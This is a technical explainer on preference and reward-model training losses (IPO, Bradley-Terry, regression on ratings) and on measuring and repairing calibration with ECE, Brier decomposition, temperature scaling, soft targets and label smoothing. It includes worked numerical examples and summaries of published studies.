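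Even exact targets give correct probabilities only if the model can fit each pair's target. Otherwise, squared error is minimized at the average gap, which doesn't correspond to the average probability. For example, if a model can't distinguish two pairs with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, it averages their gaps of 2.20 and 0 to get 1.10, which the sigmoid converts to 0.75. With cross-entropy or the Brier loss, the same model would output the correct average, 0.70.

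A more common shortcut is to code the votes as numbers, with +1 for the first answer and −1 for the second. The average of the votes is then

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

and squared error drives the gap to this value. A 70% pair gets a gap of 0.4, which the sigmoid reads as 0.60. The error grows as annotators agree more:

| True share q | Gap at the minimum, 2q − 1 | Sigmoid of the gap |
|---|---|---|
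| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

A perfectly trained model would therefore give 73% to an answer that everyone prefers. More data would not help, because the error comes from applying the sigmoid to a number that is not a log-odds. The correct conversion is (z + 1)/2, which turns 0.4 back into 0.70.

That conversion can produce probabilities above 100% for a model that scores each item separately, because the gaps between scores add up. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, each with probability 0.7, the three gaps of 0.4 put A 1.2 above D. The formula then gives A a 110% chance of beating D. Bradley-Terry scores with the same three probabilities give 93%.

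Squared error on the gap also produces large gradients for mislabelled pairs when the model confidently disagrees with the label, whereas the Brier loss produces small ones. Its gradient is 2(z − t), where z is the gap and t is the target, and the size of this gradient has no upper limit. A gap of −4.6 with a target of +1 has a gradient of −11.2, compared with −0.99 for cross-entropy and −0.02 for the Brier loss. A gap of 3 with the same target has a gradient of +4, so training lowers the gap even though the prediction was right. In practice this keeps most gaps near the range from −1 to 1, where gradients are less extreme, but switching an already confident model to this loss is likely to cause large changes at first.

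### Identity preference optimization

The best-known use of squared error on a gap trains the language model itself, with no separate preference model. Azar and colleagues proposed it in 2023 as identity preference optimization (IPO), in response to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO also works directly from comparisons. Both methods measure how far training has shifted the language model towards one answer and away from the other:

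h = ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − ln(π(B) / π₀(B))

Here π is the probability that the language model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it. DPO multiplies h by a constant β, treats the product as a score gap and applies cross-entropy. IPO instead uses a squared error. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the loss, with A as the winner, as

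(h − 1/(2τ))²

where τ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A vote for B makes the target −1/(2τ), so averaging over the votes puts the minimum at

h = (2q − 1)/(2τ) = (q − 1/2)/τ

When τ is 0.5, the targets are +1 and −1 and the 70% pair again gets a gap of 0.4.

IPO's shift is linear in the preference probability, whereas DPO's is linear in the log-odds. With τ = 0.1, IPO shifts a pair in which A is preferred 70% of the time by 2, which multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by 7.4. It shifts a unanimous pair by 5, which multiplies the odds by 148. With β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds by about 4,800 for the 70% pair and without limit for a unanimous pair.

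That missing limit was the reason for IPO. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), IPO's designers argued that DPO overfits the data when preferences are certain or nearly so, and that the drift penalty then stops having an effect. If each pair has only one vote, every preference in the dataset looks certain. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that in the original work's synthetic bandit problem, a toy setting with a few fixed choices, DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. The experiment supports the explanation but doesn't show how much the difference matters for a large language model.

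IPO's target comes from maximising the language model's expected win rate rather than a learned score. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) restates this goal using a reward equal to the probability that people prefer an answer to a random one from the starting model. This reward always lies between 0 and 1 and does not require a Bradley-Terry assumption.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats IPO as one of a family of objectives that apply a function to the preference probability before averaging. IPO uses the identity function, which leaves the probability unchanged and gives the method its name. Using the log-odds instead would give Bradley-Terry scores if people's preferences follow that model. In the paper's formula, IPO's solution depends on both people's preferences and how the competing answers were sampled, much as the Borda ranking does.

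A fixed target has drawbacks too. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO sets the same target shift for every pair, regardless of how strongly the starting model favoured the losing answer. Suppose the starting model makes the losing answer e⁸ (about 3,000) times as likely as the winning one, as can easily happen with long texts. A shift of 5 then leaves the losing answer about 20 times as likely, even though the loss is zero. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* adds that the loss constrains only the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Both probabilities could fall sharply while the ratio stays on target.

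To recover a preference probability from the shift h, one has to reverse IPO's formula and compute 1/2 + τh, because h is not itself a probability. For a pair on which 70% of people agree, with a shift of 2, this gives 0.70, whereas applying the sigmoid to the shift gives 0.88.

### What earlier classification research tested

Interest in squared error for preference models comes partly from older research on general classification, where a network assigns an input to one of several classes. Two studies that are often relevant here applied squared error to the network's raw outputs. This loss is similar to the one on score gaps, so their results provide little evidence about the Brier loss on probabilities.

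Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared the two losses on 28 tasks in language, speech recognition and computer vision. They kept the settings other researchers had chosen for cross-entropy, apart from the learning rate and a rescaling of the loss on tasks with 42 or more classes, and averaged five runs per task. Squared error was at least as accurate on 22 of the 28 tasks, including 12 of 14 in language and 7 of 8 in speech. Most differences were small, and the larger ones went in both directions. Squared error reached 73.2% against 69.4% for cross-entropy on a small paraphrase dataset, but 74.6% against 77.0% with one image network on ImageNet.

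The paper mentions that squared error is also known as the Brier score, which can be confusing because its networks had no softmax, the function that turns several outputs into probabilities and that reduces to the sigmoid when there are two classes. Hui and Belkin removed the softmax because it "appears to impede optimization". Squared error after a softmax is the Brier loss, so its vanishing gradient is a likely reason. Without the softmax, the network learns to output 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. On a 70% pair, its two outputs would settle at 0.7 and 0.3, and applying a softmax to them would again give 0.60. The study measured classification accuracy but not calibration.

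*Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) does examine calibration. With two classes coded as +1 and −1, it shows that expected squared error is smallest when the network's output f equals 2q − 1, where q is the probability of the +1 class, so (f + 1)/2 estimates q. The paper proves that for very wide networks with one hidden layer, this estimate approaches the true probability everywhere as the data grow, but the guaranteed rate is very slow. The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(4d − 2)), where n is the number of examples and d the number of input dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) times as much data. Actual errors may fall much faster than the bound.

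They object that cross-entropy's ideal output grows without bound as q approaches 0 or 1, so a network with bounded outputs can't represent near-certainty. For example, if the score gap can't exceed 4.6, the probability can't exceed 0.99. This matters little for preference data, because annotators often disagree and few true probabilities are that extreme.

In experiments with image networks, Hu and colleagues repeated each run five times and measured the expected calibration error:

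| Dataset and network | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, squared error | Calibration error, cross-entropy | Calibration error, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 0.028 | 0.0097 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 79.8% | 78.9% | 0.094 | 0.068 |

The networks trained with cross-entropy were visibly more overconfident. But the squared-error networks did better partly because their outputs were converted correctly, using an extension of (f + 1)/2 to more than two classes. Most of the images also have one obviously correct label, unlike preference data. The study is a reason to test squared error on preferences, and later researchers have done so, including in a 2026 comparison that also covers sums of the two losses.

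### Regression on ratings of single answers

The third loss needs no comparisons. Annotators rate each answer on a scale, and a separate scorer learns to predict the rating by minimising (r − rating)². The developer can then compare two answers by their predicted ratings.

A predicted rating is meaningful on its own, unlike a Bradley-Terry score. For example, a developer can discard every answer rated below 3 without comparing it with other answers. But the difference between two predicted ratings is not a log-odds. If a scorer predicts 3.2 and 2.7, the sigmoid of the difference is 0.62, but the training does not fit this number to the share of people who prefer the first answer.

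The ranking can also differ from people's preferences, because squared error trains the scorer to predict the average rating. Suppose three annotators rate A at 4, 4 and 0, and all rate B at 3. Two of the three prefer A, but A's average is 2.67 and B's is 3, so the scorer ranks B higher.

Until 2024, researchers had trouble comparing the two approaches fairly because public datasets had either ratings or purpose-made comparisons, but not both. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia, 2024) added comparisons to the HelpSteer2 dataset, whose answers already had ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. Three to five annotators compared each pair of answers and marked how strong their preference was. Dropping pairs with wide disagreement or no overall preference left 6,766 for training.

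Strength of preference in the comparisons correlated closely with the difference in helpfulness ratings, at 0.90. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. Training a scorer only on the ratings would give it no signal for separating those answers.

Wang and colleagues trained scorers from the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs with a known better answer. The score is the average accuracy over four categories:

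| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

They conclude that the best version of each method performs about equally well, and that using all the information the annotators gave matters more than the choice of method. Plain Bradley-Terry training ignores how strong a preference is, whereas a rating difference of 3 indicates a stronger preference than a difference of 1. Accounting for strength in the Bradley-Terry loss closed most of the gap. Plain Bradley-Terry training scored higher than helpfulness regression on reasoning (97.9 against 95.8), but lower on safety (90.5 against 94.6) and difficult chat comparisons (80.3 against 84.2).

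Using both kinds of data, one after the other, gave the best result. Extrapolating from the regression model through the combined one then raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on the leaderboard in October 2024.

A year later, a larger study by Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, got very different results. They trained scorers from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, using the same two datasets and the same benchmark. Regression did better for 37 of the 40, by an average of 13 points. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, regression scored 83.2 and Bradley-Terry training scored 68.7. The largest difference was for Falcon3-10B-Instruct, with 85.9 against 57.7.

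Several choices in the design favoured regression. The Bradley-Terry models used the plain loss, which ignores strength of preference, and trained for one pass over the data, while the regression models trained for two. The comparison dataset also leaves out pairs that annotators could not rank, so the regression models learned from more answers. The researchers combined the regression models' five predicted ratings into one score using the weights that gave the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons, so these models benefited from both ratings and comparisons. However, the researchers also used held-out comparisons to choose the final version of each Bradley-Terry model.

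These choices probably don't explain all 13 points, because ignoring strength of preference lowered the score by only 1.2 points in the Nvidia experiment and, more importantly, many of the Bradley-Terry runs seem to have failed outright. On RewardBench's ordinary chat category, where the model compares a good answer with a bad one, Falcon3-10B-Instruct scored 53.1 after Bradley-Terry training, close to the 50 expected from guessing, and 95.5 after regression. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry method.

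The small dataset is a likely cause, since it has fewer than 7,000 comparisons, each reduced to a single winner, whereas the ratings give five numbers for every answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a plain Bradley-Terry scorer from the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model on about 80,000 pairs from another collection, and it scored 90.6 on RewardBench. That collection may suit the benchmark better, so the larger number of pairs may not account for all of the 22-point improvement. The result does show that the loss doesn't prevent a model of this size from doing well.

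Differences in training seem to explain better than model strength why Ahrabian and colleagues' findings differ from Nvidia's at 70 billion parameters. No one has tested the 70-billion-parameter model with the later study's settings, though. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap between the methods narrows for stronger models, but their own results fit this poorly. The average gap is 5 points for the nine models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and 17 points for the 19 with more than 7 billion. Gemma-2-9b-it, one of their two examples of a strong model with a small gap, has a gap of 15.8 points.

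Both studies measured only how often a scorer picked the better answer, not whether its scores predict the share of people who prefer an answer. Wang and colleagues call their regression scores "well-calibrated", but they mean that the scores mostly stay between 0 and 4 and match the descriptions on the rating scale. The scores of their best model, which finished with Bradley-Terry training, ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark's answers. To predict the share of people who prefer an answer, a rating model would first need a formula, fitted to real comparisons, that turns rating differences into probabilities.

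## Measuring and repairing calibration

Researchers check a preference model's probabilities against votes on pairs that the model did not train on. A single vote is weak evidence about a prediction, because an answer that 70% of people prefer still loses about three votes in ten. So researchers group similar predictions and compare the average predicted probability in each group with the actual share of votes.

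### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, the researcher sorts the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and plots the share of votes for the first answer in each bin against the bin's average prediction. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it:

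ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average prediction in bin b − observed share in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. For the ten pairs below, ten annotators again make up the whole population of interest, so the shares are exact. Both models are invented.

| Pair | Share preferring the first answer | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
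| 2 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The bold model outputs three different values, which fall into three bins:

| Prediction | Pairs | Average share | Distance | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
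| 0.95 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Its ECE is 0.12. The cautious model's ECE is 0, because the average share is 0.70 for the six pairs at 0.70 and 0.40 for the four pairs at 0.40.

ECE depends on how predictions are binned. If all ten of the bold model's predictions go into one bin, the average prediction and average share are both 0.58, so the ECE drops from 0.12 to 0. When each pair has only one vote, very narrow bins cause the opposite problem and make even a perfect model appear miscalibrated. The share in a bin with ten votes on 70% pairs will differ from 0.70 by an average of 0.11 by chance, compared with about 0.01 in a bin with a thousand votes. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) adds that ECE also depends on how a model's predictions are spread out, which makes it a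 poor tool for ranking models by calibration. A small difference in ECE between two models, or between two papers with different bins, therefore means little.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier loss needs no bins, and some researchers report it as a measure of calibration. It measures other things as well. Take all the pairs that receive the same prediction p, and let c be the average share among them. The average Brier loss then splits into three parts:

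average of (p − y)² = average of (p − c)² + average of (c − q)² + average of q(1 − q)

The first part is calibration error. The second is lost resolution, the error from giving the same prediction to pairs that differ. The third is disagreement among annotators, which no model can reduce. The cross terms vanish because the differences c − q average to zero within each group.

| Part of the Brier loss | Cautious model | Bold model |
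|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.015 |
| Lost resolution | 0.042 | 0.003 |
| Disagreement | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Total | 0.222 | 0.198 |

The bold model has a lower Brier loss than the cautious model, although its calibration is much worse. It separates popular first answers from unpopular ones almost perfectly, while the cautious model predicts 0.40 for a pair where 80% prefer the first answer and 0.70 for one where 40% do. The bold model also has the lower cross-entropy, at 0.609 compared with 0.636. A drop in Brier score after switching losses therefore doesn't show that calibration improved.

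With one vote per pair, q is unknown, so the last two parts can't be separated. Researchers then use a version that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. In this version, the model's loss equals the loss from always predicting the overall average, minus resolution (how widely the group averages c spread around that average), plus calibration error. For the bold model this gives 0.244 − 0.061 + 0.015, which is again 0.198.

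The two measures can also disagree in real experiments. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared five ways of tracking a reward model's uncertainty while it learns from a small number of comparisons. On a simulated walking robot, their method had the lowest ECE, but an ensemble of separately trained networks had the lowest Brier score. They ran each method only three times on this task, so the rankings could be partly due to chance.

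### Every pair has two orders

In a preference dataset, "first" and "second" are only positions, unlike classes such as "spam" and "not spam", so anyone can rewrite a pair with its answers exchanged. This turns a prediction of 0.7 with a vote for the first answer into a prediction of 0.3 with a vote for the second. When the data include both orders of every pair, if 60% of votes in the bin around 0.7 go to the first answer, then 40% of votes in the bin around 0.3 must go to the first answer. A correct reliability diagram is therefore symmetric about the point (0.5, 0.5).

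*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, computes ECE on a test set that contains every pair in both orders. The exact error would be the same with one order or both, but the binned estimate can depend on the order in which each pair is written. In the resulting diagram, an overconfident model produces a line that is too flat, above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, as the bold model does at 0.15 and 0.95. An underconfident model produces an S-shaped curve.

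Doubling the data by adding a copy of each comparison with the items swapped and the label flipped adds no new evidence. If ten comparisons become twenty rows, error bars should still be based on a sample size of ten. Doubling also fixes the average label at one half, and a model that always outputs 0.5 has a Brier loss of exactly 0.25.

Many preference datasets store each pair as a winner and a loser, which invites a serious mistake. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model scores ten votes on 70% pairs, and the file always lists the winner second. For the seven votes that go to the popular answer, the model gives the second answer 0.7. For the other three it gives the second answer 0.3. But the second answer wins every time, so the observed frequency is 1 in both bins and the ECE comes out as

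0.7 × |0.7 − 1| + 0.3 × |0.3 − 1| = 0.42

The model is perfect, and the error comes entirely from the file format.

One remedy is to add the reversed rows. Another is to fold the diagram in half, plotting the predicted probability of the answer with the higher probability in each pair against how often that answer wins. In the example, that answer has a predicted probability of 0.7 and wins seven times in ten, so the ECE is 0. The folded diagram runs only from 0.5 to 1. Zhou and Biyik list the preferred item second in every pair and explain that their reliability diagrams therefore cover only half of the probability line.

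A model that scores each item separately needs only half a diagram, because the other half is its mirror image. A model that reads both items together has to process each pair in both orders, because filling in the reversed row as 1 − p would assume that the model has no position bias, which is one of the things to test.

### How well calibrated reward models are

In early work from 2022, Anthropic found that its helpfulness models were well calibrated. It used a folded diagram, which plotted how often the models ranked a held-out pair correctly against the difference between the two scores. Anthropic had usually trained these models on each comparison only once.

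The more recent *RewardUQ* trains reward models with up to 32 billion parameters, starting from either Qwen3 models or versions of them that another team had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Each model makes one pass over its training set, which holds between 62,000 and 273,000 pairs. On RewardBench, the ECE is mostly below 0.1, less than half the ECE that *SCOPE* reported for a chatbot judge's token probabilities on human votes.

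An ECE of 0.1 is roughly the error of a model that outputs 0.80 when the correct probability is 0.70. The result also makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers kept only training settings whose ECE on validation data was at most 0.05. The smallest models mostly predicted values near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident otherwise. Larger models were more overconfident, and the researchers give this as the reason that increasing model size brought diminishing gains on their combined score for accuracy and confidence.

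Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, examined the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each benchmark question has four answers, one of them correct. They converted the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items, and computed ECE with ten bins. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, though not always. Calibration and accuracy were most closely related on safety and on spotting off-topic answers, and least closely on mathematics and on following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies gradually in the first two areas, whereas a small mistake can ruin an answer in the other two.

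Part of this correlation may be automatic. If a model is almost certain about everything, its calibration error is close to its error rate, so more accurate models will appear better calibrated. Choosing the best of four answers is also a different task from comparing two. Thies and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated on either task and miscalibrated on the other.

A larger problem affects both benchmarks. Their questions have a known better answer, so the probabilities are tested against the model's own mistakes. A model that outputs 0.7 and is right 70% of the time on such questions knows how reliable it is. Whether it would also output 0.7 when three annotators in ten disagree is a separate matter, and only votes from several people on the same pairs, or a large number of single votes on contested pairs, can settle it. (Researchers also study a related property called pairwise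 calibration, in which the combined votes of several reward models should match the split among annotators.)

Calibration also depends on the form of the model. In a separate experiment, Thies and colleagues used two small datasets, one of voters' rankings of six German political parties and one of film ratings. Decision trees that predicted each pair directly gave the best-calibrated pairwise probabilities after a standard rescaling of their outputs. Calibration became poor when the researchers converted the same predictions into one score per item. Such scores have to satisfy the Bradley-Terry assumption, which the direct predictions violated.

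### When training produces calibration by itself

Some ordinary reward models are well calibrated even though nobody trains them to have a low ECE. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok et al., 2023) offers an explanation. It proves that a predictor is nearly calibrated exactly when no smooth adjustment of its outputs would lower its expected loss by much.

An adjustment here is a rule that sees only the output p and replaces it with p + η(p). For example, it might turn every 0.95 into 0.85. Smooth means that the shift η changes no faster than p does, so similar outputs receive similar shifts. The theorem measures miscalibration by the smooth calibration error s, which is the largest possible average of (y − p) × w(p) over all smooth weightings w with values between −1 and 1. For the Brier loss it states that

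s² ≤ largest possible reduction in loss ≤ 2s

The proof takes a few lines. Expanding the square shows that an adjustment reduces the average loss by

2 × average of (y − p)η(p) − average of η(p)²

The first term is at most 2s and the second is subtracted from it, so the upper limit is 2s. The lower limit comes from shifting each output p by s × w(p), where w is the weighting that achieves s. The first term is then 2s² and the second is at most s², so the loss falls by at least s². If a shifted output falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearest end of the range lowers the loss further.

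For the bold model, s is 0.043, so by the theorem the largest reduction is between 0.002 and 0.086. It is actually 0.015, achieved by changing outputs of 0.95 to 0.85, 0.70 to 0.60 and 0.15 to 0.30. This reduction equals the calibration part of the model's Brier loss. For the cautious model, both s and the largest reduction are 0. Its loss is higher than the bold model's, but no rule that uses only its outputs can lower it.

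Allowing only smooth adjustments avoids a flaw in ECE. Take the two pairs from earlier sections with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and a model that outputs 0.7 for both. Its ECE is 0. If the outputs change to 0.701 and 0.699, and each value gets its own bin, the ECE rises to about 0.2. A rule that isn't smooth could move one output to 0.9 and the other to 0.5. The smooth calibration error stays close to 0 because a smooth rule can't move two such close outputs so far apart.

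The theorem suggests why ordinary training often produces calibrated models. A network can easily make many smooth adjustments to its predictions. For example, it can multiply all score gaps by a constant by rescaling its last layer. If such a change would lower the expected loss, training has probably made it already. However, this argument applies to the loss on new data. If a model has memorised its votes, no adjustment would lower its training loss by much, but simply reducing its confidence would greatly lower its loss on new votes. This is consistent with models being well calibrated when they see each comparison only once.

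### Temperature scaling

If some smooth adjustment does lower the loss on new data, a developer can apply it after training. Temperature scaling uses the simplest one. It divides every score gap by the same number T, the temperature:

p = σ(z / T)

A temperature T above 1 moves all predictions towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. The favoured answer never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Błasiok and co-authors also prove a version of their theorem for cross-entropy, in which the adjustment acts on the score gap. Dividing the gap by T is an adjustment of this kind unless the gaps are extreme.

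The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out votes. At that point, the average of z(p − y) is zero, so the errors no longer grow with the size of the gap. For the bold model the best temperature is 1.82:

| Average share | Score gap | Prediction before | Gap divided by 1.82 | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 1.62 | 0.835 |
| 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.615 |
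| 0.30 | −1.73 | 0.15 | −0.95 | 0.278 |

Fitting a temperature to the overconfident model lowers its ECE from 0.12 to 0.018, its cross-entropy from 0.609 to 0.549 and its Brier loss from 0.198 to 0.183. Adjusting each of the three outputs separately could reduce cross-entropy only to 0.548, so a single temperature achieves nearly all of the possible improvement. The cautious model's best temperature is 1, which leaves its Brier loss at 0.222. Overconfidence is therefore easier to repair than poor resolution, and a developer choosing between two models should compare them after fitting a temperature to each.

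Because T is a single number, estimating it doesn't take much data. With 500 single votes on pairs like these, the estimate would usually fall between about 1.7 and 2.0. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* applies the same correction to its judges by multiplying the gaps by a constant, which is equivalent to dividing them by T.

Temperature scaling also suits pairs because it preserves swap symmetry, meaning that σ(z/T) and σ(−z/T) still add up to 1. Platt scaling, a common alternative, multiplies the gap by one fitted number and adds another. For a separate scorer, the added number should be zero, because any other value would favour one position. Fitting on both orders of every pair guarantees that it is zero.

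A single temperature can't correct errors that differ between kinds of prompt. Suppose a model's score gaps are twice as large as they should be on coding questions but correct on medical ones. A compromise temperature leaves the model overconfident about code and makes it underconfident about medicine, even if the overall reliability diagram looks good.

### Fitted temperatures in a 2026 study

*Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reports how large these corrections can be and how well they carry over to new tasks. The paper studies decision models, which read a situation, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option without writing any text. Jev, a commercial model whose workings are not public, made this format popular. Choosing between two answers to a prompt is a special case of the format, but most of the study's tasks are different,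 such as routing a request to the right team or checking it against a policy.

Geuter and colleagues took the probabilities from a chatbot's next token, as with the LLM judges described earlier, but allowed more letters than A and B. They tested four open models this way, then trained them with cross-entropy on 261,561 questions. The targets were often fractions, taken from human votes or from a stronger model's probabilities. Training adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed. The resulting models are called Jeff 1.1. Geuter and colleagues tested them on OpenDecisions, a set of 2,352 questions they built for this purpose.

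They fitted a separate temperature for each of three question types, using questions kept out of training:

| Model | Choice among options | Yes or no | Ordered scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, before training | 5.96 | 7.24 | 7.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B, after training (Jeff 1.1) | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.11 |
| Gemma 4 12B, before training | 3.84 | 4.67 | 5.68 |
| Gemma 4 12B, after training (Jeff 1.1) | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.06 |

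A temperature of 5.96 turns a two-option prediction of 0.99 into 0.68. On hard multiple-choice questions, it cut the ECE of the untrained 31-billion-parameter model from about 0.21 to 0.08. Training removed most of the overconfidence. The fits before and after training used different held-out questions, but this hardly affects the comparison, since an earlier version of the trained model, fitted on the same questions as the untrained one, had temperatures between 1.25 and 1.47. No other loss tested clearly improved on cross-entropy's calibration after temperature fitting.

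Much of Gemma's overconfidence seems to come from instruction tuning, the stage that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. With the same plain prompt, the 31-billion-parameter chatbot's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, while the raw model's confidence was 1.6 points too low. That fits the theorem, since raw language models are trained to minimise cross-entropy, and later stages often train for other objectives. But the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed the reverse, with its raw version overconfident by 10.2 points and its chatbot version by only 0.8.

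Some of the temperatures transferred badly. For the earlier versions of the two trained Qwen models, many of the fitted values were below 1, which makes predictions more confident. Applying them lowered the smaller model's score on OpenDecisions, an average of accuracy and calibration, from 66.6 to 64.6. In response, Geuter and colleagues set a minimum temperature of 1. Even with this minimum, temperatures fitted in the same way lowered Jev's score from 80.1 to 78.8.

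The failure most relevant to preference models occurred on 35 questions whose exact answer probabilities are known. These resemble a contested pair, where the right output is a fraction. The fitted temperatures lowered the untrained 31-billion-parameter model's score on them from 76.3 to 52.5, and that of its earlier trained version from 84.4 to 78.1. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions, but there is a plausible explanation. A temperature fitted mostly on questions with one right answer corrects for the model's mistakes, and that correction may not suit questions on which people disagree. A developer who wants to predict annotators' votes should fit the temperature on annotators' votes, from the kinds of prompt the model will receive.

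The software around a model can also undo the repair. The benchmark on which Jev's makers and their rivals compete counts a yes-or-no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 as a failure to answer. The published code for serving the Jeff models therefore changes any such probability to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. If a developer phrased a comparison as a yes-or-no question and the model correctly computed 0.70, the code would return 0.801.

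## Single votes, vote fractions and strength of preference

When several annotators have voted on the same pair, a developer must choose a target for the loss. In the running example, the developer can store ten rows, seven labeled 1 and three labeled 0, or a single row with either a soft target of 0.7 or the majority label of 1.

### Ten votes, one fraction or one majority label

Ten single votes and a soft target of 0.7 give the same average gradient for the score gap, under both cross-entropy and the Brier loss. A majority label gives a different one:

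| Target | Cross-entropy gradient at p = 0.5 | Brier gradient at p = 0.5 | Prediction at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten single votes | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Soft target of 0.7 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Majority label of 1 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 1 |

If A receives seven of ten votes and the model gives A a probability of 0.5, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logit is −0.5 for each vote for A and +0.5 for each vote for B. The average is (7 × −0.5 + 3 × 0.5) / 10 = −0.2. Using the vote fraction as a soft target gives the same gradient, 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. The label enters the gradients of both cross-entropy and squared error linearly, so averaging the gradients has the same effect as averaging the labels first. Absolute error, however, is minimized at 1 when the ten votes are separate targets and at 0.7 when the target is the vote fraction.

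Storing each vote as a separate row still differs in practice from storing the vote fraction as a soft target. Separate rows give more weight to pairs with more votes, since ten rows count ten times as much as one. They also make training noisier. When the prediction already matches a soft target of 0.7, the soft target produces no gradient, but each separate vote would still move the score gap up or down. Most importantly, a network that memorises a soft target of 0.7 predicts 0.7, while one that memorises a single vote moves towards a prediction of 0 or 1.

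That protection is weaker with few annotators. If 70% of people prefer one item in a pair, three annotators will all agree 37% of the time, making the vote fraction 0 or 1. With ten annotators, this happens 3% of the time.

A majority label removes the dissenting votes, so nothing in the data pulls the prediction back from 1. Suppose the dataset has many 70% pairs that the network can't tell apart. The minimum is then the chance that a majority of the annotators on a pair choose the more popular answer:

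| Annotators per pair | Prediction after training on majority labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 11 | 0.92 |

A developer who pays for more annotators but keeps only the majority's choice therefore gets worse probabilities. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports that preference datasets typically reduce several votes to a majority label. In the paper's four datasets, the majority's average share of the votes ranged from 63% to 84%.

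### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces every label of 1 with 1 − α and every label of 0 with α, where α is a small number such as 0.1. For a pair with true share q, the average target becomes

q(1 − α) + (1 − q)α = q + α(1 − 2q)

Cross-entropy and the Brier loss both have their minimum at this value. With α = 0.1, a 70% pair gets a prediction of 0.66, a 90% pair gets 0.82 and a unanimous pair gets 0.90. Only a 50% pair keeps the right probability. Recording one vote in ten backwards would have the same effect on average.

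A model that has learned its smoothed targets well is therefore underconfident. The developer can reverse the shift by computing (p − α) / (1 − 2α), which turns 0.66 back into 0.70.

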